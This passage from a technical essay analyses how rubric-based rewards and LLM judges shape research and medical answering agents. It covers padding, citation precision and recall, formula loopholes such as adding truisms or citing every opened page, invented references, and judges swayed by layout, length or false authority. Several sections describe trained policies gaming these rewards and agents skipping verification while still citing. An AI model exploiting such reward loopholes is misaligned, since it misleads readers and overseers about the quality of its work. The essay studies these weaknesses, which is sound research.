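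DeepSeek-V4-Pro did detect the padding in the science answers. When it marked repetition and unhelpful material as a separate criterion, almost none of the trained answers it had preferred passed. It apparently gave more weight to the extra coverage than to the length, and a reader might do the same. Someone who asks for a literature review usually wants broad coverage, whereas a parent with a feverish baby needs to know whether to go to hospital.

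Results on physician-written criteria were mixed. In the same experiments, the trained medical policy's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians had agreed on for judging whether a response suits the user's situation, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the responses on both sets, so the difference comes from the content of the criteria. The policy covers more of what physicians want mentioned but handles the user's situation worse. None of these studies had people compare the answers, and such a comparison would be the most useful missing evidence.

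### Whether heavier penalties fix it

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and propose reweighting the criteria as a next step. Ryu and colleagues have since tried the reweighting, by having a language model raise the weights of the absence criteria, and they compared it with other changes to the reward:

| Reward during training | Wins against the untrained model | Average length (characters) |
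|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added, on necessity and correctness | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Every sentence scored for necessity and correctness | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Reweighting barely helped, and on HealthBench the win rate fell slightly, from 7.1% to 6.3%. This suggests that the weights are not the only problem. The result fits better with the claim that the checklists are incomplete, because penalizing one fault more heavily doesn't correct another that no criterion covers.

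It is more surprising that the two general criteria failed, because they directly address these faults. One requires that the answer contain nothing unnecessary, repeated or padded. They probably failed because the judge gives only a yes or no for the whole answer. If each of the 16 sampled answers contains at least one needless sentence, they all fail, and the criterion gives GRPO no training signal.

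The successful version distinguishes an answer with three needless sentences from one with thirty. The sentences that help to meet a criterion share one unit of credit equally, so five sentences making the same point get a fifth each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets. The reward is the harmonic mean of the usual rubric score and the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, so a high value on one can't make up for a very low value on the other.

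This policy met 32.5% of the criteria by weight, against 35.7% with the ordinary reward and 22.6% before training. Its answers were rated more complete than the ordinary policy's (5.73 against 5.34), even though they were less than half as long. These results are the best evidence so far that much of the damage occurs because the ordinary reward doesn't penalize added material. However, the final judge gave higher ratings for the same qualities that this reward had trained, so some of the improvement was to be expected.

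*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a different cause, the weighted sum, which lets a policy miss the one decision that matters and make up the points by meeting easy, less important criteria. The paper left the wording of the medical criteria unchanged but grouped them, so that a group earned credit only if the answer met all of its criteria. The score on the physicians' shared criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% brought the score only to 27.1. Reweighting the criteria left it at 25.3, even with triple weight on critical criteria and no credit for formatting.

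Grouping doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because it also increases the penalty for errors. If a group contains an absence criterion, an answer that violates that criterion now loses credit for the whole group.

A cleaner experiment would keep the questions, the judge and the length limit fixed and change one thing at a time. One policy would get extra weight on absence criteria that some sampled answers meet and others fail, and a control policy would get the same extra weight on presence criteria. A third would have grouped criteria but no absence criteria. Each version would need several training runs, and people would compare the answers without knowing which policy wrote them. Some of these readers would want a quick decision and others a thorough survey. If only the extra weight on absence criteria helped, missing penalties would be the main cause. If grouping helped without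 any absence criteria, the weighted sum would be the problem. If the readers who wanted a survey preferred the ordinary policy's long answers, part of the apparent decline would be due to the judges' preference for brevity.

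## Citations as a scored requirement

The policies in the medical and science experiments answered from memory, so their judges had no sources to check the claims against. A research-writing agent does have sources, so if its report says that a market will reach $20 billion and links to a page, anyone can open the page and look for the figure. Citations should therefore make a report harder to fake, but only if the judge checks them. A criterion such as "cites its sources" could mean any of five checks, and the easiest ones catch very little.

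### Five checks

In this invented example, a report contains the sentence "The home-battery market will reach $20 billion in 2030", followed by a link.

| Check | What it takes | A link that passes this check but fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| A citation is present | A program looks for a link | The link names a market study that nobody ever published |
| The source exists | A program opens the link or looks up the title | The page is real but covers batteries for electric cars |
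| The source is on the topic | A model reads the title or a summary | The page forecasts a home-battery market of $12 billion |
| The source supports the sentence | A model or a person reads the relevant passage | The page says $20 billion, but a battery maker wrote it, and the agent left out three independent forecasts of about $12 billion |
| The source is good evidence, fairly chosen | Someone who knows the field compares it with other sources | |

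In the five-criterion rubric from the first example, a grader needs only the first check to score "cites at least five sources", but needs the fourth to penalize a figure that its source doesn't support.

A program can run the first two checks on every answer during training, but the fourth requires reading. DR Tulu's training used 32 questions per step with eight answers each, and the finished agent gives about 36 citations per answer on scientific questions. At that rate, a judge would have to check about 9,000 citations at every step.

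A reader can't detect a failure of the fifth check from the report or the cited page, because the page gives the battery maker's figure exactly as the report states it. Someone has to read the agent's search log or repeat the search to find the three lower forecasts. If the agent searched only for high forecasts, the log won't show them either.

### Precision and recall

Researchers usually measure the fourth check with two numbers. Citation precision is the share of a report's citations that support the sentences they follow. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that have a supporting citation.

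For example, a report makes ten claims that need a source. Six of them have one citation each, and three of those citations hold up. Precision is 3/6, or 50%, and recall is 3/10, or 30%. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 + 0.3} = 0.375$$

An agent can raise these numbers without doing more research. If it deletes the three bad links, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 30%. If it also deletes the seven unsupported claims, recall rises to 100% too, and the report has three claims left. Deleting an unsupported claim often improves a report, but neither number measures whether the reader needed that claim.

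Shao and colleagues report both measures for their own agent and several commercial products from 2025. They use 100 questions from ScholarQA-CS2, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Ai2 ScholarQA is a fixed pipeline that answers literature questions using Claude Sonnet.

| System | Citations per answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 77.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5 with search | 28.1 | 67.8% | 45.6% |
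| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 8.6 | 68.5% | 29.4% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | not given | 47.3% | 37.6% |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 61.2 | 92.4% | 81.2% |
| DR Tulu | 35.8 | 90.5% | 71.6% |

On this measure, each of the four commercial products adequately supported less than half of the claims that needed a source. The number of citations was a poor indicator of their quality. OpenAI's agent gave nine times as many citations as Gemini 3 Pro, in much longer answers, but most of its claims that needed a source still lacked adequate support.

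Precision counts a real page that doesn't adequately support its claim the same way as a page that doesn't exist, so Perplexity's 47.3% doesn't mean that it invented half its sources. The comparison also somewhat favors DR Tulu, which attaches the exact snippet behind each claim. OpenAI's systems give only web addresses, so the evaluators had to scrape the pages. If the scraper couldn't read a page, the judge may have had nothing to confirm the claim with. The models behind these products are now more than a year old, so the figures may not describe their successors.

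### How DR Tulu's citation reward works

DR Tulu's training rewards cover the first four checks in some form. A small format reward gives 30% of its points for including at least one citation. A separate citation reward covers the other three:

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

$R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of cited source IDs that match something the agent retrieved, so an invented ID lowers it. To compute $\overline{F_1}$, a model splits the answer into claims, and the judge gives each cited claim two marks. The recall mark is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. The precision mark is 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if not. An uncited claim gets 1 for precision, and for recall it gets 0 if it needs a citation and 1 if it doesn't. $\overline{F_1}$ is the average F1 over all claims.

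Here is what the formula gives for variations on the report with ten claims, assuming that each of its six citations has a different source:

| Version of the report | $\overline{F_1}$ | $R_{\text{fmt}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with real sources throughout | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| The three unsupportive sources are invented | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Original plus seven statements too obvious to need a source | 0.59 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
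| Only the three supported claims remain | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The penalty for invented sources works as intended, but adding seven truisms raises the reward by 0.17 because each gets full marks and pulls up the average. The precision mark has very little effect, since a snippet that supports a claim is bound to be relevant to it, and F1 is zero if the snippet doesn't support the claim. The judge reads all the snippets cited for a claim together, so an agent can add two useless links beside a good one without losing points. These are properties of the formula, and a policy may never learn to exploit them.

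During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 65.3% to 90.5%, and its citation recall rose from 51.6% to 71.6%. The citation reward presumably helped, but how much is less clear than it first appears.

Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after 650 steps because it had leveled off and its many judge calls were slowing training. They then compared training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without the reward. The average benchmark score was 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it. Even on ScholarQA-CS2, which includes citation precision and recall, the score was 86.4 with it and 86.7 without it. They conclude that the rubric reward drives the gains.

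That is reasonable for overall scores over that stretch of training, but both branches started from a policy that had already spent 650 steps learning to cite with the reward on. The comparison therefore shows that the habit survived another 650 steps, but not whether the policy would have learned it without the reward. Citation performance dropped later in the main run, however, and Shao and colleagues turned the reward back on from step 3,350 until the end at step 4,000.

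### When support becomes relevance

The fourth check can turn into the third. Shao and colleagues also tested agents on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants and measured, among other things, the share of cited claims that their sources fully supported. When only a source's title was available, the judge was instructed to count the source as supporting the claim if the title suggested that it was relevant.

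An example answer from DR Tulu on this test shows why that matters. It cites a page titled "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6" for the statement that variant catalogs emphasize the need for functional studies. The page might contain such a remark, but a list of variants is an unlikely source for it. A judge given only the title would probably accept the citation because the gene and the disease match.

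### Copying the source

A claim is easiest to support when it repeats its source. If an agent copies a retrieved sentence word for word and cites the snippet, the judge will find full support, and the agent hasn't had to compare or condense anything. For example, a report on home batteries could quote two cost forecasts accurately, fail to mention that only one includes installation, and still get perfect citation precision.

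DR Tulu's evolving criteria can include one that penalizes such copying, but Shao and colleagues give no figures for how often the policy copied or how much the criterion reduced it.

DR Tulu's judge isn't given the sources, so it can only infer copying from a sentence's style unless the criterion quotes the copied passage. A program that measured the overlap between each sentence and its cited snippet would cost less to run and probably be more reliable, although it would miss close paraphrases.

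### Rewarding a chain of evidence

Even if every cited sentence has support, together they may not support the conclusion. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward for this problem, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards. The paper applies it to agents that search for short answers to very indirect questions, not to agents that write reports.

One of their training questions starts with a body that raises money for three health organizations. It continues through a hospital, a city of stone buildings, the city's bus station and a highway, and finally asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The answer is the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. The reward works as follows:

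1. Before training, a model breaks the question into single-step criteria, with placeholders for whatever the question leaves unnamed. One might be "E2 is a city that once served as a country's capital".
2. The judge checks whether the agent's final response names everything that a criterion refers to.
3. With the names filled in, the judge checks whether the pages cited in the response support the criterion.
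4. A program connects criteria that share a name, and keeps only those that link, directly or through others, to the final answer.

The rubric reward is the share of criteria that pass every step. Step 4 matters because each criterion is easy to satisfy on its own. For example, many cities have been capitals, but the agent needs the one that also has the right hospital and bus station.

Zhang and colleagues then combine this with a check on the final answer. Let $o$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $\hat r$ be the rubric reward divided by the highest one in the group. The total is

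$$R = 0.7\,o + 0.3\,o\,\hat r$$

A wrong answer earns nothing, however well the agent documents it.

These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter agent, averaged over four search benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 30.3% |
| Then a right-or-wrong reward | 28.7% |
| Then the full citation-aware reward | 36.6% |
| The same, without requiring names (step 2) | 34.3% |
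| The same, without requiring a connected chain (step 4) | 31.9% |
| The same, with rubric credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

A larger agent, with 30 billion parameters, scored 43.0% with the citation-aware reward and 37.0% with the right-or-wrong one.

In these tests the agents could use 128,000 tokens per question, twice the limit during reinforcement learning. At the shorter limit, the right-or-wrong reward raised the smaller agent's score from 22.8% after supervised training to 27.8%. At the longer limit, it made the agent slightly worse than supervised training alone. Zhang and colleagues think the agent had learned shortcuts that work when tokens are limited but fail on questions that need more checking. The number of searches and page visits supports this, since it kept falling under the right-or-wrong reward but rose again under the citation-aware one.

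On the question about the scenic road, for example, the larger agent trained with the right-or-wrong reward suggested the city might be Ottawa but never established whether it was. It then wrote that "we can provide a citation for the transfer of the road" and answered correctly, citing Wikipedia pages on the highway and the parkway. Those citations may well be accurate, so a measure of precision would not show that the agent had skipped most of the question. When trained with the citation-aware reward, the agent took 41 rounds instead of 21, identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited a source for each step.

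The improvement is partial. On a set of questions that all the larger agents solved, with about 10.1 criteria per question, the agent trained with the right-or-wrong reward met 4.0 criteria with a connected chain, and the one trained with the citation-aware reward met 5.2. In another example, the question describes a spy who blew his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The agent found an article in which an old acquaintance recognized the spy in Shanghai. It noticed the difference, reasoned "but we can cite that", and moved on. Zhang and colleagues present this as a fully verified solution, and the final answer was right, but the citation doesn't quite support the criterion.

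Step 3 also has a loophole. The judge compares each criterion with all the cited pages together, so the supporting page doesn't need to be the one linked beside the claim. An agent could exploit this by citing every page it had opened. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this and count at most 20 cited pages per response. The trained agent cited only 4.3 pages on average, so it apparently didn't exploit the loophole.

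The judge was right on 95.1% of 164 citation-based marks checked by hand. But those marks came from ten responses written before reinforcement learning, before the policy could learn what the judge overlooks. The comparisons also omit the most relevant variation, which would keep the names and the chain but drop the citation requirement, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from citing sources and how much from having to work through the whole question.

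Some of the benefit carried over to report writing. On DeepResearch Bench, the larger agent scored 37.5 after supervised training, 39.3 with the right-or-wrong reward and 42.0 with the citation-aware one. These scores measure comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, so they don't show whether the reports' citations improved.

Training directly on reports would be harder. Each clue in an indirect question can become a criterion, but a request for a market-size report contains few clues. It also has no single correct answer, so $o$ can't be used to withhold credit from a well-documented mistake. When Zhang and colleagues gave rubric credit to wrong answers as well as correct ones, they got the lowest score in the table.

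### Whether people and judges like citations as such

If readers liked citations for their own sake, training on their preferences would teach an agent to add more, even ones that supported nothing. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, looked for such a preference in people's choices between pairs of cited answers to scientific questions. They used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, made by 102 researchers, and 169 from ResearchQA, made by PhD-level annotators. Four open models then judged the same pairs.

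Their statistical model estimates how each feature of an answer changes its chance of being preferred when the other features stay the same. Besides the number of citations, it includes their diversity, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. It also accounts for the answer's length and how much of its content is unique. The table gives the change in percentage points for an increase of one standard deviation:

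| Feature | People, SciArena | People, ResearchQA | Model judges, SciArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 | +5.2 to +7.5 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 | −12.8 to no clear effect |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 | not measured |

People preferred answers with more diverse sources and, among answers with equally diverse sources, those with fewer citations. For example, an answer that cites five sources twice each has the same diversity as one that cites them once each, but twice as many citations. People probably disliked the repetition. A criterion that counts distinct sources at least avoids rewarding this repetition, unlike one that counts citations.

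The results are correlations. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether citations support the text, so the results can't show whether people prefer citations that do. The annotators could open the sources but may not have. The closest measure is the mismatch between the citations in the text and the reference list, which is roughly a failure of the second check. Unlike the model judges, people clearly penalized this mismatch.

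The judges couldn't open the sources. To find out what they were responding to, Hou and colleagues altered the reference lists of ResearchQA answers and left the text alone. Changing the publication years or scrambling the words in the titles reduced the judges' preference for an answer by about 6 to 20 points. Wrong years in the past reduced it more than impossible years in the future. Swapping the web addresses, so that the links led to the wrong pages, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was clear for only two of the four judges. Yet this would be among the worst of these faults for a reader trying to verify a claim.

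None of these judges was a frontier model, and they compared whole answers instead of scoring individual criteria. But a rubric judge that receives only the report has the same limitation. It can confirm that a citation is present and guess from the title whether the source is on topic.

### Requiring a particular paper

Some rubrics name the paper that an answer should cite, so adding arbitrary links doesn't satisfy them. For ResearchQA, Yifei and colleagues had a model include two such criteria in every draft list of eight. They later removed any whose paper they couldn't match to an article on Google Scholar. Perplexity's agent scored under 11% on these citation criteria, while it fully met about half of the criteria on limitations or comparisons.

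This low rate is weak evidence of bad citations. In the example about term frequency and numerical reasoning, the answer cites a source in its first sentence but scores 0 out of 4 on the criterion about a 2022 paper because it doesn't refer to that paper. The source it cites might still support the sentence. Conversely, an agent could mention the 2022 paper and its main concept in passing without having opened it. These criteria come closer to the fifth check, because they test whether the agent found the work that a survey's authors thought important, but they don't test whether it represented that work correctly.

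Rates were far lower in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tests leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step. After 600 steps of training on science rubrics, the 8- and 4-billion-parameter models answered 368 ResearchQA questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge, they met 0.0% to 0.8% of the citation criteria, whether or not training used this method, and about 35% to 65% of each other type of criterion.

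Yang and colleagues describe no search tool, so the models apparently answered from memory, and a model of that size can't be expected to recall which paper a survey discussed. The rates by type are also available only for step 600, so they don't show whether rubric training harmed the models' ability to cite. Perplexity's agent could search, which makes its 11% more informative about research-writing agents.

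If a model can't search but earns credit for naming papers, training can reward it for inventing them, and a judge without search is unlikely to notice. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, marked 89.5% of all criteria as met in the answers of the 8-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, while Claude marked 46.0% as met. GPT-4o-mini's marks on the citation criteria alone would be more revealing, but Yang and colleagues don't report them separately, so it is unknown whether the judge gave credit for invented references.

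## Tables, length and numerical ranges as scored requirements

A judge can open a cited page and check whether it supports the claim. It is less obvious what a judge should look up for a heading, a table or a numerical range, and many rubrics require only that these be present.

Yang and colleagues print two complete rubrics from the data behind their experiments. One goes with a question about the usual age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation that mostly affects children between one and four. A good answer needs a sentence or two, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Several ask for facts, while others ask for features such as these:

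- a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit"
- a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors
- the exact phrase "ligament laxity"
- two names for the injury, at least twice each
- an age span with its lower and upper bounds in the same sentence

Another criterion is a brief, direct statement. The second rubric is for a probability question about a single die, whose answer is 1/2. It gives credit for at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings.

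Many of these are surface requirements, which a program could check from an answer's form alone. A policy that learns to write numbered sections under headings can earn some of the credit for them on almost any question.

### Templates in trained answers

Yang and colleagues trained their models on medical and science rubrics like these. In the runs that used the full rubric at every step, answers from late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. Every late answer to a science question ran to the length limit.

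The paper describes these answers in one paragraph, without counts or a sample, so it is hard to tell how empty the lists were. Other measurements fit the description. The 8-billion-parameter model's ResearchQA score from the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. The model's writing also became more predictable. Its entropy, which measures how varied its word choices are, averaged 0.295 over the second half of training, against 0.347 in a run that left a random part of each rubric out of the reward.

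The length limit may explain some of the fall, since an answer cut off mid-list lacks the rest of its content. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, still marked nearly nine-tenths of the criteria as met. ResearchQA's criteria require things like comparisons, limitations and examples, not headings, so the judge apparently counted layout as content. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat the training without the formatting criteria, so it is only a plausible guess that those criteria produced the templates.

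### Judges that read whole reports

Research reports have far more presentational features that can impress a judge than medical answers do. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on complete reports in *DeepResearch RewardBench*. They collected reports by 19 families of agents and search-equipped models on questions from two existing benchmarks, and scored them with each benchmark's own rubric and judge. They then grouped reports on the same question into 160 pairs, 138 triplets and 33 sets of four.

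The reports in each group had to have fairly close scores, and their lengths could differ by no more than 10%, not counting web addresses. Three annotators with PhD-level training ranked each group. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and Liu and colleagues discarded the groups the annotators still couldn't agree on.

These are some of the results, as percentages:

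| Model | Better of two | Best of three | Full order of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9 | 60.1 | 47.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 87.5 | 79.7 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9 | 91.3 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0 | 62.3 | 42.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (reward model) | 68.1 | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (reward model) | 66.3 | 69.6 | 53.6 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

The language models were clearly better on pairs than the reward models, which had been trained on ordinary chat answers. GPT-4.1's 91.9% accuracy is somewhat suspect because it had helped with early scoring for some of the labels. It was also much less accurate on triplets.

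These judges compared reports side by side, whereas a rubric judge in training usually scores each report on its own. When Liu and colleagues asked for a separate overall score for each report, accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 24.8 points, and Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 52.5%. The scores clustered around 80 and 85, which produced many ties, and a tie counts as an error. The judges worked without the benchmarks' rubrics, and a list of yes-or-no criteria would probably spread the scores more. But judging a broad criterion such as "analyses the topic in depth" is much like giving an overall score.

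### What misled the judges

Liu and colleagues then read 52 wrong judgments by three models on 20 hard cases:

| What went wrong | Judgments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge used features outside the rubric | 33 | It preferred recent papers and test results, while the rubric mostly rewarded explanations |
| It lacked knowledge | 4 | It called a real box-office record fabricated |
| It overlooked missing sources | 4 | It treated an exact percentage as evidence |
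| It took structure or length for depth | 4 | It preferred diagrams and headings to a shorter, better-sourced report |
| It gave no reasoning | 7 | All seven came from Gemini 2.5 Flash |

The largest group is less worrying than it sounds, because its 33 judgments reflect disagreement with a rubric more than judges mistaking form for content. In the printed example, the question is whether small language models gain more from reinforcement learning or from imitating a larger model. The rubric gives a third of its weight to the reasons imitation works better. The report with the higher score covers those reasons, but it cites only a blog and one older model, which it cites repeatedly. All three judges preferred a report with 32 different references and measured results on mathematics tests, which is a reasonable choice for a judge without the rubric.

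A question about Streamable HTTP, a way of connecting AI models to outside tools, is a better example of that. One report is about 6 kilobytes long and cites the official specification. The other is 27 kilobytes long and has diagrams, code, many headings and performance figures from a single blog. DeepSeek-V3 chose the longer one, and every reason it gave concerned structure or apparent detail. (It is unclear how two reports of such different lengths passed the 10% filter.)

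Exact numbers can have a similar effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared two reports answering a question about neural networks that keep learning. One had 40 real references. The other had none, but it mentioned a "60.82% power reduction" and named a journal. Gemini preferred the second report for its specific detail, "even if the specific citations are not real".

A correct number can also count against a report. Two reports on Chinese films gave the same correct box-office figure, about $2.1 billion. Qwen3-235B misread the Chinese unit for a hundred million as a billion, so it read the figure as ten times too large and called it a fabrication. It raised this objection against only one of the reports.

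Liu and colleagues write that judges are frequently "intimidated" by dense tables and numerical data, but four judgments out of 52 are thin support for "frequently". An automated classification of all the wrong judgments attributed 5.5% to structure or length and 8.8% to overlooked sourcing. The reports were matched for length, which removed most of the opportunities for length to mislead judges. Nothing keeps answers equally long in training, so these shares could be far too low there. Structure and breadth together accounted for about 19% of errors on the Chinese-language questions and under 2% on the English-language ones.

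Neither the errors nor the accuracy figures separate tables from other requirements. A direct test would keep a report's table but shuffle the numbers among its cells, then check whether the judge still gives credit for the comparison. Fan and Yoon ran a similar test on medical answers, deleting the required content and leaving the general remarks.

### Long answers and signs of authority

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LongJudgeBench, a benchmark of 1,966 outputs averaging more than 9,000 tokens, along with human scores, rankings or other judgments. The collection as a whole is not restricted to outputs of similar length. It includes 200 Chinese research reports from DeepResearch Bench and 640 new documents with their original tables, figures and layout.

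With rubrics, eight judges ordered pairs of DeepResearch Bench reports the same way people did 70.8% of the time on average, up from 54.8% without them. On the new documents, agreement rose only from 41.8% to 47.9%. These last figures may be below 50% partly because a judge's tie counts as wrong unless people also gave a tie. People scored the new documents on logical structure, presentation and bias, so even good marks for presentation are hard to predict.

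The judges were less accurate on longer outputs in the new documents and in a set of scientific surveys. In the DeepResearch Bench reports, accuracy was highest in the second-shortest quarter, and in creative writing it didn't fall with length. These results concern how hard long texts are to judge, and don't show whether judges prefer them.

In one example, a chemist asks how to simulate an external electric field when the orientation of a molecule is uncertain. The answer is about 12,000 tokens long. Most of it explains general commands and other software, and only a few sentences deal with orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The gap alone proves little, because some judges give nearly everything a 9, and GRPO removes a bonus that every answer receives. The example doesn't show whether Qwen3-Max would have ranked a short answer about orientation below this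 one, which is what matters for training.

Chen and colleagues wrote each request for the new documents in four styles, one of which contained superficial signs of authority and hidden flaws in logic. They gave these prompts to the models that wrote the documents, and the paper doesn't report results by style, so it doesn't establish whether false authority misleads judges.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly, though on short factual answers and creative writing. They attached invented labels to pairs of answers and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were swapped. Judges also favoured answers labelled as coming from expert or educated authors. Four of the six judges never mentioned the date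 when explaining their choices on factual questions, and the other two mentioned it about half the time.

The judges were older models, and an explicit label is cruder than anything an agent would usually put in a report. Still, their failure to mention the labels casts doubt on the error classes in DeepResearch RewardBench, which rely heavily on judges' explanations. A judge influenced by a table might attribute its choice to the depth of the analysis, and some of the 33 judgments in the largest class could be such cases.

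### Whether longer reports score higher

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found almost no link between length and quality score in *DEER*, a benchmark of 50 expert-level report tasks with GPT-5.2 as the main judge. Across 800 reports by 16 systems, the correlation between word count and average quality score was −0.02, and the rank correlation was 0.10. If judges generally mistook length for quality, longer reports should have scored higher on average.

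Han and colleagues also calculated the correlation between length and quality for each task, because an overall correlation near zero could result from a preference for long reports on some tasks and short ones on others. The correlation was between −0.2 and 0.2 on 36 of the 50 tasks. With only 16 reports per task, about 27 tasks would fall in that range by chance if length and quality were unrelated, so there is no sign of opposing preferences that cancel out.

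This is better evidence about the average report than a few striking failures are. It is also consistent with those failures, because a judge can badly misjudge one 12,000-token answer without favouring long answers in general. But the instructions to DEER's judge probably also reduced the influence of length.

The judge scores each report on 101 fixed items, using a page of task-specific guidance from an expert. For example, the guidance for a report on a planning algorithm called value iteration requires a proof that each update brings any two estimates closer together. If a report fails the guidance relevant to an item, the judge must give that item no more than 6 out of 10, however much other material the report contains.

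Han and colleagues tested several versions of these instructions by comparing judges' scores with experts' ratings of 45 reports. Averaged over five judges, the correlation was 0.63 when the judge gave only an overall impression, 0.64 with the detailed items alone, 0.63 with the guidance alone and 0.73 with both. Each correlation covers just three reports at a time, so the exact values are noisy, but scoring many general items separately apparently helped little without the expert's knowledge of the task.

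The judge also distinguished presentation from content. The five deep research agents scored 7.1 to 7.5 for format and style, but only 4.2 to 4.8 for fulfilling the request. A judge that mistook good formatting for good content would have given more similar scores for the two.

DEER's result isn't a reliable guide to training, because the 16 systems it compared had no opportunity to learn what this judge rewards. Their reports differ in length for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if one policy kept making its own reports longer. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding unrequested material to medical answers did raise their scores.

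The length analysis also leaves out the part of DEER that rewards quantity by design. One of its measures counts the claims in a report that have support, along with recaps and statements that need no citation. For $N$ such claims, the score is

$$\min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{\max(N-1,\,0)}{15}\right\rfloor + 1,\; 10\right)$$

Every 15 additional claims raise the score by one point, up to a maximum of ten. A closing section that repeats 15 earlier claims would therefore earn a point on this measure. The effect on the total is small because this is one of several measures, but a policy in training could discover the tactic.

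Judges with only general instructions may be more sensitive to style than DEER's judge, which had plenty of specific criteria. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) examined the quality scores ChatGPT gave 99,277 journal articles based on their titles and abstracts, with no criteria specific to each article. In many fields, these scores rose with the length and complexity of the abstract more than human scores did. In a sample of 500 clinical medicine articles, words per sentence correlated at 0.31 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.15 with Thelwall's. However, good researchers may simply write longer sentences, and results for abstracts may not apply to reports.

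### Scoring a numerical range

Suppose a criterion is "gives a quantified range", and three reports forecast a value as 40–60, 1–1,000 and 50–52. All three meet the criterion, so a judge would be correct to give them the same credit.

The rubric for nursemaid's elbow avoids this problem in one place by requiring the exact interval "2 to 3 years" for the age of peak incidence. This was possible because the peak age is already known, unlike the size of a market in 2030.

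Other parts of the reward may widen or narrow the range. A penalty for false statements favours very wide ranges, because they are rarely wrong. A judge that treats a precise figure such as "60.82%" as evidence may favour narrow ranges, because they look better researched. In both cases, readers can no longer judge how much the writer knows from the width of the range.

If the true value $x$ later becomes available, the interval score can grade a range from $l$ to $u$:

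$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\; l-x) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\; x-u)$$

The score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it, and lower is better. Here $\alpha$ is the chance of a miss that the writer accepts. For a 90% range it is 0.1, so each unit by which the range misses costs 20 points. If the true value is 55, the scores are as follows:

| Range | Width | Distance outside | Interval score |
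|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 50–52 | 2 | 3 | 2 + 20 × 3 = 62 |
| 1–1,000 | 999 | 0 | 999 |

The factor $2/\alpha$ makes an honest range the best choice. If a writer raises the upper end by one unit, they always lose 1 point for the extra width, and they avoid losing up to 20 points if the true value is above the old upper end. The loss and the expected gain are equal when the chance of that is 1 in 20. The writer therefore gets the best average score from a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value is above the upper end and a 5% chance that it is below the lower end.

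If a GRPO group consists of these three reports and the reward is $-S$, the advantages are +0.75 for 40–60, +0.66 for 50–52 and −1.41 for 1–1,000. The overconfident range, 50–52, gets almost as much reinforcement as the good one, 40–60, because the absurd range scores so much worse than both. Capping $S$ at 100 would change the advantages to about +1.24, −0.04 and −1.20, but the policy would then gain nothing by narrowing a range from 1–1,000 to 1–500.

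### Coverage

A writer's 90% ranges are well calibrated if about 90% of them contain the true value. This share is called coverage. Checking a single range isn't enough to judge calibration, because a well-made 90% range still misses one time in ten, and a careless one can contain the true value by luck.

Measuring coverage takes many questions. An agent whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time still has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine of ten independent questions right. With 100 questions, a well-calibrated agent's result would typically be within about 3 points of 90%, so a rate of 70% would stand out.

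The questions also need to be fairly unrelated. Ten forecasts for home-battery markets in 2030 could all fail because of one change in subsidies, so they provide much less evidence than ten forecasts on different subjects.

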